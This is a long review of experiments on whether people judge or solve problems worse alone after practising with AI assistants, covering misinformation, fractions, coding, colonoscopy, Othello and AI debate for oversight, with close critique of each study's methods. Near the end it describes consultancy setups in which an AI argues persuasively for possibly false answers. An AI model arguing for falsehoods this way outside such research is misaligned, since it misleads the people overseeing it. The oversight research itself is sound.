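The first two studies have the same estimate, but only the first could support a claim of verification on loan. In the third, people who practised with AI did slightly worse, but by less than the researchers had decided would matter. Trattner calls the fourth result a "relative transfer penalty". If the TRC is also high, people do better while they have the assistant but worse than the comparison group once it is gone, which is a worse outcome than verification on loan.

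Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, since a wide enough margin would let almost any two groups count as equivalent. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of people required. Trattner estimates that a proposed test of his learning theory would need about 530 people per group for a margin of 2 points and 2,100 for a margin of 1.

Two versions of an assistant and two comparison groups already give four ETEs, and a second delay or another outcome would add more. Researchers should name the main comparison in advance or correct for testing several.

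### A study that couldn't separate order from assistance

Trattner also describes a real experiment, mainly to show what can go wrong. He and his collaborators had 552 American adults practise on ten health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first, another judged the evidence before seeing the answer, and a third practised working with sources. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims, with evidence cards but no AI answer.

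Both AI groups had also taken a short test of eight claims straight after practice.

| Group | First four claims, with AI | Last four claims, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Evidence first | 92.1% | 64.3% |

Everyone had the assistant for the first four claims and lost it for the last four, so the gaps of about 19 and 28 points, which look like TRCs, could also reflect fatigue or practice. Fatigue would lower scores on the last four claims and make the gaps overstate the assistant's effect, while practice would raise those scores and make the gaps understate it. The researchers shuffled the claims, so harder claims at the end can't explain the drop, but shuffling doesn't remove the effects of fatigue or practice. They could have largely separated the effect of order from that of assistance by giving half of the people the assistant for the last four claims instead.

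Judging before seeing the answer takes more effort, so the evidence-first group may have been more tired by the end. Its larger gap could therefore reflect fatigue rather than greater dependence on the assistant. Comparing the two gaps cancels out an order effect only if the effect is the same in both groups.

The delayed test was inconclusive. The evidence-first group's odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 0.791 times those of the answer-first group, with a 95% interval of 0.624 to 1.002. If the answer-first group had been right 70% of the time, the evidence-first group would have been right about 65% of the time, with an interval of about 59% to 70%.

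This result just misses statistical significance, but that doesn't show that the order made no difference. Under the same assumption, the data fit a loss of ten points better than a gain of one, and an equivalence test with a 5-point margin was inconclusive. The result doesn't support the idea that people learn more if they have to look at the evidence first, but it isn't strong enough to show that they learn less.

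Even a clear difference would have been hard to explain, because the two AI groups differed in whether people committed to an answer, whether they could revise it and how much feedback they received, as well as in what they saw first. The study had no group without extra practice and used fixed sets of claims at each stage, so it couldn't show whether anyone had become better or worse than before. It also couldn't test whether people would have caught the assistant's mistakes, because the assistant always displayed the correct answer.

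Trattner's account compares only the two AI groups. It doesn't give the results for people who practised with sources. Comparing the AI groups with them would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to use an assistant at all.

### Limits of the protocol

Nobody has validated Trattner's profiles. For instance, nobody has tested whether people with a "verification on loan" result cope better when their assistant fails than people with a transfer penalty. Until someone does, the profiles only describe results, and employers shouldn't use them to certify a tool or its users.

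The ETE also doesn't show why a group did better or worse later. A group might do worse because it checked less evidence, received less feedback or trusted the assistant's explanations too much to think about them. To find out which, researchers would have to vary these separately.

In some jobs, withdrawing the assistant for a test could hurt people. A radiologist who normally has an AI aid shouldn't lose it while she diagnoses real patients. Trattner recommends using simulations, past cases or other low-risk exercises instead. The radiologist may behave differently when she knows that no patient is waiting for her answer. But for many past cases, doctors already know what happened to the patient, so researchers can judge her answers better than they could have at the time of diagnosis.

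## Do people judge claims better alone after AI help?

Very few experiments have let people practise judging claims with an AI system and then tested them on new claims without it. One of them, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), ran for a month, and its main result is that people ended up worse at the task. The study recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain. Each was to attend three online sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4, and judge whether news items were real or fake. Every item was a headline with a picture, and the fakes were AI-generated.

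### A month of talking to a persuasive chatbot

Each session had three parts. People judged four items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone. (In the second and third sessions they also judged two old items, which the researchers left out of the analysis.)

The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people of the right answer, in up to nine exchanges per item. In one published conversation, a participant correctly judged a headline about the World Economic Forum to be fake, with 60% confidence. After the chatbot answered questions about who founded the forum, what it does and whether it has a political agenda, the participant's confidence rose to 75%. The participant had learned a fair amount about the forum, but nothing that would help them judge a fake headline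 on another topic.

The analysis covers 67 people. Another 28 dropped out, and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, after the dialogue compared with before it | +21.3 points |
| New items at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (not significant) |
| New items after the dialogue, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
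| The same comparison, fake items only | About −26 points |
| The same comparison, real items only | About −3 points (not significant) |

(The last two figures are calculated from the published trend per session.)

### Did the chatbot make people worse?

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, a public summary of the study, reports that "some people got worse the more they used AI chatbots". The data don't support that claim. Everyone in the analysis attended the same three sessions, so it compares earlier sessions with later ones, not light users with heavy ones. Four items per test are also far too few to show which individuals got worse. A person whose true accuracy stayed at 60% would still have a 36% chance of scoring lower in week 4 than in week 0.

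The average decline of 15.3 points is harder to dismiss, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 24 points, calculated from the published test. But it was measured minutes after people talked to the chatbot. The judgments at the start of each later session are a better test of withdrawal, because by then people had been away from the chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy on those judgments fell by 6.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7. This is compatible with no change, but it makes a large improvement unlikely unless the later items were harder.

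The decline was 8.5 points steeper after the dialogue, but the standard error of that difference is roughly 6 points if the two estimates are independent, so the difference may be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the decline was steeper because of short-term dependence on the chatbot, or because people were tired.

The study's biggest weakness, which Rani and colleagues acknowledge, is that it had no group that did the same task for a month without AI. Scores can fall even when people don't use AI. In the *Althea* experiment, the people who read unrelated news got 58% of the claims right in the first session and only 49% of the same claims right ten days later. If they had been the only group and had used a chatbot, readers would probably have blamed the chatbot for the drop.

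Fatigue could be a cause only if it got worse from one session to the next, because people who were equally tired at the end of every session would do equally badly in weeks 0 and 4. People may have become more bored or made less effort over the month, since each session lasted about 40 minutes and they had to discuss four news items at length.

Oddly, though, the whole loss was on fakes. If people had stopped trying and were guessing, their accuracy on real items should have fallen too, whereas if they had just become more willing to answer "real", it should have risen. A mixture of the two could leave accuracy on real items unchanged, and so could a true loss of skill at spotting fakes.

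Harder fakes could also explain the decline. The researchers distributed only 49 items across the three sessions, and the paper doesn't describe rotating them between sessions. If each session had its own share, it had about 16 items, perhaps eight of them fake, and two or three unusually convincing fakes in week 4 could account for much of the decline. The statistical test also treats every judgment as separate evidence, although many people judged the same few pictures, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests.

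Losing more than a third of the participants matters less for this result because the analysis compares the same 67 people with themselves. A change in who took part therefore can't have produced the decline, but we don't know whether the people who left would also have declined.

The study also can't show whether people had become easier to mislead. The researchers removed the six of their 55 items that their system misclassified, so no trial included wrong advice. When people started out wrong, they switched to the right answer in 81% of conversations, and when they started out right, they kept their answer in 99%. Someone who always adopted the chatbot's view would have scored 100% on both measures.

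### A comparison with people who had no AI

Unlike the month-long study, the *Althea* experiment by Churina and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of two AI-help groups or to a group that read unrelated news. AI help raised accuracy by about 25 points in the first session, but ten days later neither AI group did detectably better or worse than the news readers on new claims.

This is the best evidence so far, and it suggests that a single session has no lasting benefit. It doesn't rule out a modest loss or gain, or that a month of regular use causes harm that one session doesn't.

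The group that investigated the claims without the system's help scored 77.1% on the new ones, but this may not show that practising alone helps. The group was recruited separately and had a high dropout rate. The same people had also scored 75.8% in the first session, when they could search the web, and it would be surprising if one short session had taught them to do as well without searching. The new claims weren't much easier, judging by the news readers' scores. These people may have been good judges to begin with. Some may also have kept searching in the second session, as they had been told to do in the first, since nobody was watching them.

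### Correcting a belief and learning to judge

A conversation with an AI system can change what someone thinks about one claim without changing how they judge the next. If a chatbot convinces Colin that a photograph of a riot is fake, he has one fewer false belief. To judge the next photograph better, he would need to have learned something more general, such as to look for hands with too many fingers or to check whether any news outlet reported the event it shows.

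AI systems are good at correcting individual beliefs. In an experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), people named a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with an AI. Their average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, while a control group's fell by 1.4 points. Of the people who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

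A single message tailored to the person, with no conversation, also lowered belief, by about 10 points more than the control condition did. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the information rather than the conversation. Information about one theory may not help a person judge a different one, and the experiment didn't test whether it does.

Corrections can last. Rani and colleagues describe the reduction in an earlier experiment of this kind, by Costello and colleagues, as large and durable. In *Althea*, however, the AI groups' lead on the old claims fell from 26 or 27 points straight after the first session to 8 or 9 points after ten days, so only about a third of the correction survived.

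One possible reason for the difference is that the conspiracy experiments dealt with a belief that each person already held and had explained in their own words. The *Althea* participants checked assorted claims, and few of them probably cared much about questions such as whether Duolingo had apologised for a German lesson that called J. K. Rowling mean.

Teaching people a general method is a different intervention, and it is also difficult. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions, one of which had no briefing. The fullest briefing taught 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in false claims, such as appeals to fear or to authority. It also reminded people that a claim can use such a strategy and still be true. People practised spotting the strategies in three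 claims, with feedback, and then rated how believable 20 new claims were from 1 to 7.

The study measured the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims. Across all claims, the full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. It widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) on claims about topics people found unfamiliar, and by 0.04 on familiar ones. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance as a secondary test. Belief in true claims didn't fall.

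Participants in that experiment judged claims without an AI assistant, and they were tested straight after the briefing. The experiment does show that a short lesson can carry over slightly to claims it never mentioned. This was probably helped by the lesson being about a method, whereas the chatbot conversations in the month-long study were mostly about the news item at hand.

### Does it matter how the chatbot talks?

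According to MIT Media Lab, people tended to do worse later when the chatbot gave away the answer and better when it asked focused questions. These are correlations that Rani and colleagues label exploratory, so the chatbot's way of responding may not have caused the difference.

They had a language model classify each conversation by 21 possible strategies, such as asking guiding questions, pointing to flaws in the image or playing devil's advocate. They then correlated the use of each strategy with accuracy on fake items before, during and after the dialogue. That makes up to 63 tests, of which about three would reach the usual significance level by chance. The paper discusses nine that did, so some of the associations are probably real, but it is hard to say which. (The published counts also imply that each correlation rests on 48 cases, although 67 people finished the study.)

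Even if the association is real, it doesn't show that guiding questions helped. Their use correlated with accuracy after the dialogue at 0.29, which only just reached significance. It correlated more strongly, at 0.46, with accuracy at the start of sessions, before that day's dialogue. Guiding questions in earlier sessions may have taught people something, or people who were already good at spotting fakes may have given the chatbot more reasoning to ask about. Researchers would need to assign the style of dialogue at random to find out.

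People's own impressions don't establish whether they judge claims better alone after AI help. Rani and colleagues classified 18 of the 67 participants as having started out sceptical and come to believe the AI was teaching them, even though the group as a whole showed no improvement. The paper doesn't report how accurate those 18 were. Its categories also look unreliable, because it quotes the same participant, in almost the same words, as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

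### Explanations without a recommendation

Two studies of other decisions did vary the form of help at random. In both, the form affected how people performed alone.

The older study, *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), showed people two meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat. People answered three questions about each fact, with different meals each time. The first measured what they already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested whether they had learned the fact well enough to use it on new meals.

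The researchers ran three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people, each testing a different form of help from a simulated AI. Every participant also answered some questions without AI. After some of these, they learned only whether their answer was right, and after the rest they also got a short explanation.

| Form of AI help | Learning with the AI | Learning with right/wrong feedback only | Learning with an explanation after answering |
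|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

A score of 0.2 means, roughly, that people gained a fifth of what they could have gained. Someone who went from 50% to 60% correct would score 0.2.

All three forms of AI help improved people's answers while the help was available, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than simple feedback did. People who were told that avocados are high in fat still had to look at the meals and work out the answer, a step they could skip if they were given a recommendation. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants supported the same conclusions.

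Having to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation (the middle row) did not help people learn. Gajos and Mamykina had expected it to, since it should have made people think. Trattner's later 552-person study of health claims did not find a benefit from a similar order either. People may commit to an answer, see that the AI's recommendation differs, and then accept or reject it without absorbing the reason behind it.

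These experiments have clear limits. The median session took six minutes, so the third question tested memory over minutes rather than days. The simulated AI was always right. Each experiment tested a different form of help, so none compared explanations with and without recommendations in the same group of people. Green arrows also drew attention to the explanation in the third experiment but to the recommended answer in the other two.

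### Explanations that address a likely mistake

People at work want an answer, so they may not accept an assistant that withholds its recommendation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the recommendation and changed the explanation.

Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of the AI's choice, pilates. A contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, but pilates is better because it does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the likely mistake with a model trained on choices other people had made without help.

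People made five choices alone, then 14 with one of four kinds of AI help or none, and then five more alone. The researchers analysed data from 628 people. The scores below are adjusted for how well each person did at the start.

| Practice | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen alternative | 41% |
| Own choice first, then contrast with that choice | 43% |
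| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 47% |

People who saw contrasts with a predicted mistake scored 8 percentage points higher than people who saw ordinary explanations. The difference was significant but small (0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.60), less than half a question on a five-question test. The advantage over a random contrast was only marginally significant, so it isn't certain that predicting the mistake helped. A shorter explanation that focuses on one difference may be easier to learn from, even when the contrast is random.

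The comparison with the no-AI group deserves less weight than it seems to. The researchers excluded people from the AI groups who had scored below 20% or chosen the same exercise more than half the time, but the paper doesn't mention doing the same in the no-AI group. Excluding them only from the AI groups would tend to make those groups look better, although adjusting for starting scores should reduce the problem. The paper also describes no feedback for people who practised alone, and practice without feedback is easy to improve on. These problems don't affect the comparison between kinds of explanation.

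Unlike the meal study, this one included bad advice. The simulated AI was right only 71% of the time, but people could still learn something useful from it. The final test again came straight after practice, though, and Buçinca and colleagues say further research is needed to find out whether the benefit lasts.

### Why didn't the guided steps help?

In *Althea*, people who worked through AI-guided steps were no better at judging new claims ten days later than people who were given an AI verdict. If withholding the recommendation helps people learn, the steps should have worked better. They led people through the source, the evidence and the opposing views, and asked for a judgment along the way. People who used the steps tried more ways of checking (an average of four of the five available, compared with three in the verdict group), but the number of ways an individual tried didn't predict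 later accuracy.

The guided steps may have revealed more than intended. One step was to look up what professional fact-checkers had said, and professionals had already checked nearly every claim in the study. In a published conversation about the Duolingo claim, the system displays a fact-checker's rating of "True" when the participant asks for it. Anyone who took that step could copy the rating, much as Colin copies a verdict. In the meal experiments, by contrast, the fact about avocados was useless until people applied it to the meals in front of them.

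The tests also differed in difficulty. Remembering for a few minutes that avocados are fatty is much easier than remembering for ten days how to check a news story and then doing so unprompted. Nobody has tested whether the benefit from explanations in the meal and exercise studies would last ten days.

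## What do withdrawal tests in other kinds of work show?

Researchers have studied what happens when people lose AI help with fractions, programming, medical examinations and board games. Most of these studies tested whether people could solve problems, which is different from judging someone else's solutions. A pupil can notice that a calculator's answer is far too small without being able to do the sum, and a programmer who could write a function herself may still approve a colleague's buggy version. People who get worse at solving a kind of problem have probably lost some of what they need to check solutions, but how much worse they get at solving doesn't show how much they have lost.

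### Excluding people after the help has started

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The chatbot already had each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The researchers then removed the chatbot, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

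People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems, and people who had never had it solved 74% (73% on Liu and colleagues' project page). This gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. They wanted only people who could do basic fractions, but anyone with the chatbot could solve three practice problems without knowing any fractions. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 people with it, so the group without AI lost most of its weakest members while the group with AI kept them.

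By a rough calculation, if the excluded people would have solved 20% of the final problems, including them would give about 60% for the group without AI and 56% for the group with it, a gap of 4 points instead of 17. If they would have solved none, the gap would disappear.

Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone first tried three easy problems without AI, and they excluded people who got none right or failed the attention check. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the other group. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the other group solved 77%, a gap of 6 points with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 11.

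The smaller figure is the better estimate. The new screening probably explains much of the change, but the second experiment also added a sidebar of worked examples for people without AI. The sidebar disappeared when the chatbot did, so both groups lost an aid before the test.

Both experiments still had one weakness, because the first of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice. A third of the test therefore partly measured whether people remembered a problem they had seen, and remembering it is probably easier for someone who worked it out the first time.

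### Giving up or getting it wrong

People could skip any problem, and a skip counted as a wrong answer.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI / no AI) | Solved (AI / no AI) | Skipped (AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with screening beforehand | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Counting only the problems people attempted, the gaps shrink from 17 points to about 12, from 6 to about 4, and from 13 to about 7. So a good part of each loss came from people who didn't try. (The remaining gaps may be too small, because people presumably skipped the problems they found hardest.)

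Nobody's pay depended on their answers, and people might have tried harder if it had. When skipped questions count as errors, an unaided score can't show whether someone has lost the ability to do fractions and needs practice, or can still do them but needs a reason to try.

The impatience might also wear off. Liu and colleagues tested people right after removing the chatbot, whereas Schmidt and Bjork recommended waiting for temporary effects such as boredom to pass. Most of the other experiments in this area also tested people within minutes or hours. Liu and colleagues cite an exception, a randomised trial by Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework.

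The reading experiment comes closest to testing judgment. In each question, participants read two short texts and had to say how the second author would respond to the first. In one of the final questions, the first author suggested that concrete that heals its own cracks in seawater could make road bridges last longer. The second pointed out that the chemistry seems to depend on marine conditions that bridge decks don't have. The right answer was that the first text was too optimistic. Its flaw is nearly the same as the flaw in the sports-drink claim, where the evidence came from the wrong people. But here the second author explains the flaw, so the reader has to understand a criticism rather than come up with one.

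The 13-point gap in that experiment has an interval of about 4 to 22 points and is based on three questions per person. It suggests that the problem extends beyond arithmetic, but it provides little evidence about whether people would miss a flaw that nobody had pointed out.

### Comparing people who used the chatbot differently

At the end of the second fractions experiment, people reported how they had used the chatbot. Those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Asking for hints did not necessarily cause the better performance.

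The people who asked for hints may have been more able or more motivated from the start than those who asked for answers. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the chatbot solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the group without AI. Both had practised in much the same way, so the chatbot can't explain the gap. The 37 were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the pretest found no significant differences between the groups. The pretest had only three easy problems, which may be too few and too easy to detect such differences.

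Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the kind of help at random. Their school experiment compared students who had no AI with a group given the plain GPT-4 chatbot and a group given one instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. During practice, the plain group's grades were 48% higher than the no-AI group's, and the hint group's were 127% higher. In the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI, the hint group did about as well as the no-AI group, while the plain group's grades were 17% lower.

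(These are relative changes. If students without AI averaged 50 marks, a 17% reduction would be about 8 marks.)

The guarded chatbot avoided most of the harm. It more than doubled practice grades but produced no detectable gain in the exam. The exam tested problem solving, so it doesn't show whether either group would have been better at spotting a mistake in the chatbot's working.

### When the final test isn't the practised task

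Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group data-science tasks outside their usual work. The researchers randomly gave some of them ChatGPT and training in using it. The others got training in web search and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The main analysis covers 487 people who completed two tasks of up to 90 minutes each. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 18 higher on prediction.

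Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well. This suggests only that people who had used ChatGPT knew no more than people who had attempted the same tasks with a search engine. Both groups might have learned something, or neither, so the result doesn't establish the conclusion in the paper's abstract that "little to no knowledge is retained" once the tool is gone.

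The five questions were also a limited test. One asked for the probability of getting heads three times in a row, which many consultants would already have known. With groups of this size, the margin of error on a single question can reach 9 points either way, so the result doesn't rule out a modest gain or loss. The study also didn't have anyone do another data-science task without ChatGPT, which would have directly tested whether the new ability lasted.

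Later accounts can misreport a null result like this as evidence of harm. Wiles and colleagues found no difference, but *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, describes the ChatGPT users as "less capable of answering technical questions".

Dropout could have hidden a small difference. Of the people who began, about 13% of the ChatGPT group and 17% of the others left before finishing both tasks. This gap wasn't statistically significant, and the large gains on the three tasks remained when the researchers accounted for dropout.

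Parts of the experiment did involve judging. As part of the statistics task, consultants had to identify errors in AI-written analysis plans. Those with ChatGPT did much better, scoring 12 points below professional data scientists. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to find such errors unaided afterwards.

The study did test whether people could judge ChatGPT itself. After the tasks, consultants estimated how likely it was to solve each of seven problems. On the four it couldn't solve, people who had just used it gave estimates 5 to 10 points higher than those who hadn't. So a few hours of successful work with the tool had made people worse at recognising what it couldn't do, a skill that anyone overseeing it needs.

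Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, used a final test closer to checking AI output. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which asked them to find errors in code, work out what code does and explain the ideas behind the library, but not to write any code.

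A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The gap was largest on finding errors, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

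This is better evidence about judging than the fractions experiments, because a programmer who supervises an AI has to read its code and find its mistakes. The people who practised without AI had been writing code, and they still did better at reading it. Four of these 26 people didn't finish the second task, while everyone with the chatbot did. However, the quiz came minutes after the tasks, and it didn't test whether people would notice errors without being told to look for them.

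The result also depended on keeping AI out of the comparison group. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work alone used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Liu and colleagues relied on asking people not to use other tools, so people may have had help with some of the answers counted as unaided.

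### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.

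This is closer to judging than doing fractions is, since the doctor examines evidence and decides what it shows. But she isn't checking anyone else's verdict, and the detection rate also depends on how many of the patients had adenomas, which nobody knows. Suppose doctors had been finding adenomas in 80% of the patients who had them. The fall could mean that they now found them in only 63%, or that they were as good as ever and the share of patients with adenomas had dropped from about 36% to 28%.

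*Brainrot* describes the colonoscopies as randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, but that was true only once the centres had the system. Randomisation stopped doctors from saving the easy patients for unaided examinations. It doesn't make the patients or working conditions before AI comparable with those afterwards, because colonoscopies weren't randomly assigned to the two periods.

The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without AI, in the three months after it was introduced, up from 795 in the three months before, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than their earlier rate without it. Since these systems are meant to increase detection, this suggests that something besides the doctors' skill had also changed, although a severe loss of skill could produce the same pattern.

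A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning centres to introduce AI now or later, then comparing how unaided detection changed in the two groups. Changes in season or in the general mix of patients would affect both groups. The existing study is a good reason to run that trial, but it is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose.

### When people kept their skill, or gained some

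Other studies found no loss of skill. In *Learning with AI Assistance*, Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024) had people play a decision-making game with AI help at different stages. The help improved their play while they had it, but made them neither better nor worse afterwards. The system predates current chatbots, and the game involved acting quickly rather than evaluating claims, so the study mainly shows that having help doesn't automatically lead to a loss of skill.

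In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support workers whose software suggested replies during chats. The suggestions increased the number of problems workers resolved by about 15% on average. When outages stopped the suggestions, workers who had been using the software kept some of their improvement.

An outage makes a good withdrawal test in some ways. Workers don't choose when it happens, they don't know anyone is measuring them, and they may have used the assistant for months instead of ten minutes. But chats during an outage may be unusual, and workers also improve with experience. Because the test isn't controlled, the researchers have to estimate how well the workers would have done if they had never used the assistant. The study measured how efficiently workers handled customers' problems. They could accept or ignore each suggestion, but the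 outages don't show whether they had become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

The length of exposure and the kind of work may help explain why this result differs from those of the short experiments. A support worker sees similar problems every day and has many chances to reuse a good reply.

### High scorers who did worse alone

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, tested whether people who do well with an assistant also do well without it. They used endgame puzzles from Othello, a board game in which players try to finish with the most discs of their colour. One group of 111 people played the first puzzle with a chatbot built on GPT-5.5, which the researchers supplied with the best next move. Another group of 100 had no AI at any point. Both groups then played two similar puzzles alone.

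People who played with the chatbot finished with an average of 27.3 discs out of 64, compared with 21.5 for those who played without it. On the later puzzles, the groups differed by only 0.25 discs, with a 95% interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more for the people who had used AI. This null result is more informative than the one from the consultants, because the chatbot had raised scores by almost six discs and the data make it unlikely that people kept more than about one of them.

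Among the 97 people in the AI group who finished every game, assisted and unaided scores were negatively correlated (−0.307). Li and colleagues also classified each person's performance in each round as good or bad. Of the 29 who did well with the chatbot, 11 did well alone, compared with 45 of the 68 who did badly with it.

The correlation is modest, and it doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone worse, since the AI group as a whole played about as well alone as the group without AI. But a manager who used assisted scores to pick the best unaided players would have done worse than by picking at random. One likely reason is that people who simply asked for the next move tended to score well with the chatbot and badly afterwards. Choosing a move is solving rather than judging, but people who copy an assistant's verdicts, like Colin, could show the same pattern.

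### How well people think they did

After the unaided Othello puzzles, players rated their own success on a seven-point scale. The two groups had played almost equally well, but those who had used the chatbot rated themselves higher on average (2.95 versus 2.51), a statistically significant difference.

In both groups, people who rated themselves higher tended to have more discs, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.43. So self-ratings can roughly indicate who did better within a group but still be misleading about which group did better, which is the comparison needed to evaluate an assistant.

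Bastani and colleagues found a similar problem in schools, where students who had used the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who had used AI correctly reported learning less than those who hadn't. They reported this after taking the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know. If so, an unaided test might help users as well as researchers, by correcting users' impressions of their own ability.

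People's opinions of the assistant can be misleading too. One Othello player asked the chatbot about general strategy but never for a move, and lost badly while using it. The player then tied for the best unaided score in the study, but described the chatbot as not helpful.

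## Do people who check AI output become better at it?

A rater who checks hundreds of AI-written sentences might gradually learn where the mistakes tend to be, or might only learn to work with the assistant on the screen. Most oversight experiments, including those by Bowman's team and by Recchia and colleagues, can't show which, because they were designed to measure how well people judge with help. A few recent studies went a little further by asking people about something new after the help or by testing the same pool of raters more than once.

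### Judging a debate between AI systems

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is trying to expose it, so a judge who couldn't answer the question alone might still pick the right side. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question the system.

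In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both debate and consultancy on people recruited online. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, such as that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. They chose again after either reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single consultant.

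| | People | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.)

After a debate, people who had been wrong were about three times as likely to change their answer as people who had been right. After a consultancy, both groups changed at about the same rate, as one would expect if the consultant was equally persuasive when defending true and false statements. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

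Debate seems to have improved people's accuracy, but it didn't make them reliable. They started below the 50% that guessing would give, which left more room to improve, and their final 57.6% is not significantly above either 50% or the consultancy group's final score.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment with claims about COVID-19, also found better results with debate than with consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after a consultancy.

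### Did the benefit carry over to new questions?

Those results measure assisted accuracy, because people had just read a debate about the question they were answering. Carro and colleagues also had 89 people read a debate about one subtopic and then answer a question about another subtopic of the same topic. For instance, someone who had read the debate about American policy in the 1970s might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

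Before the debate, 50.6% of these people were right about the subtopic it would cover. Afterwards, 58.4% were right about the new subtopic. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefits of debate "appeared to transfer across related subtopics".

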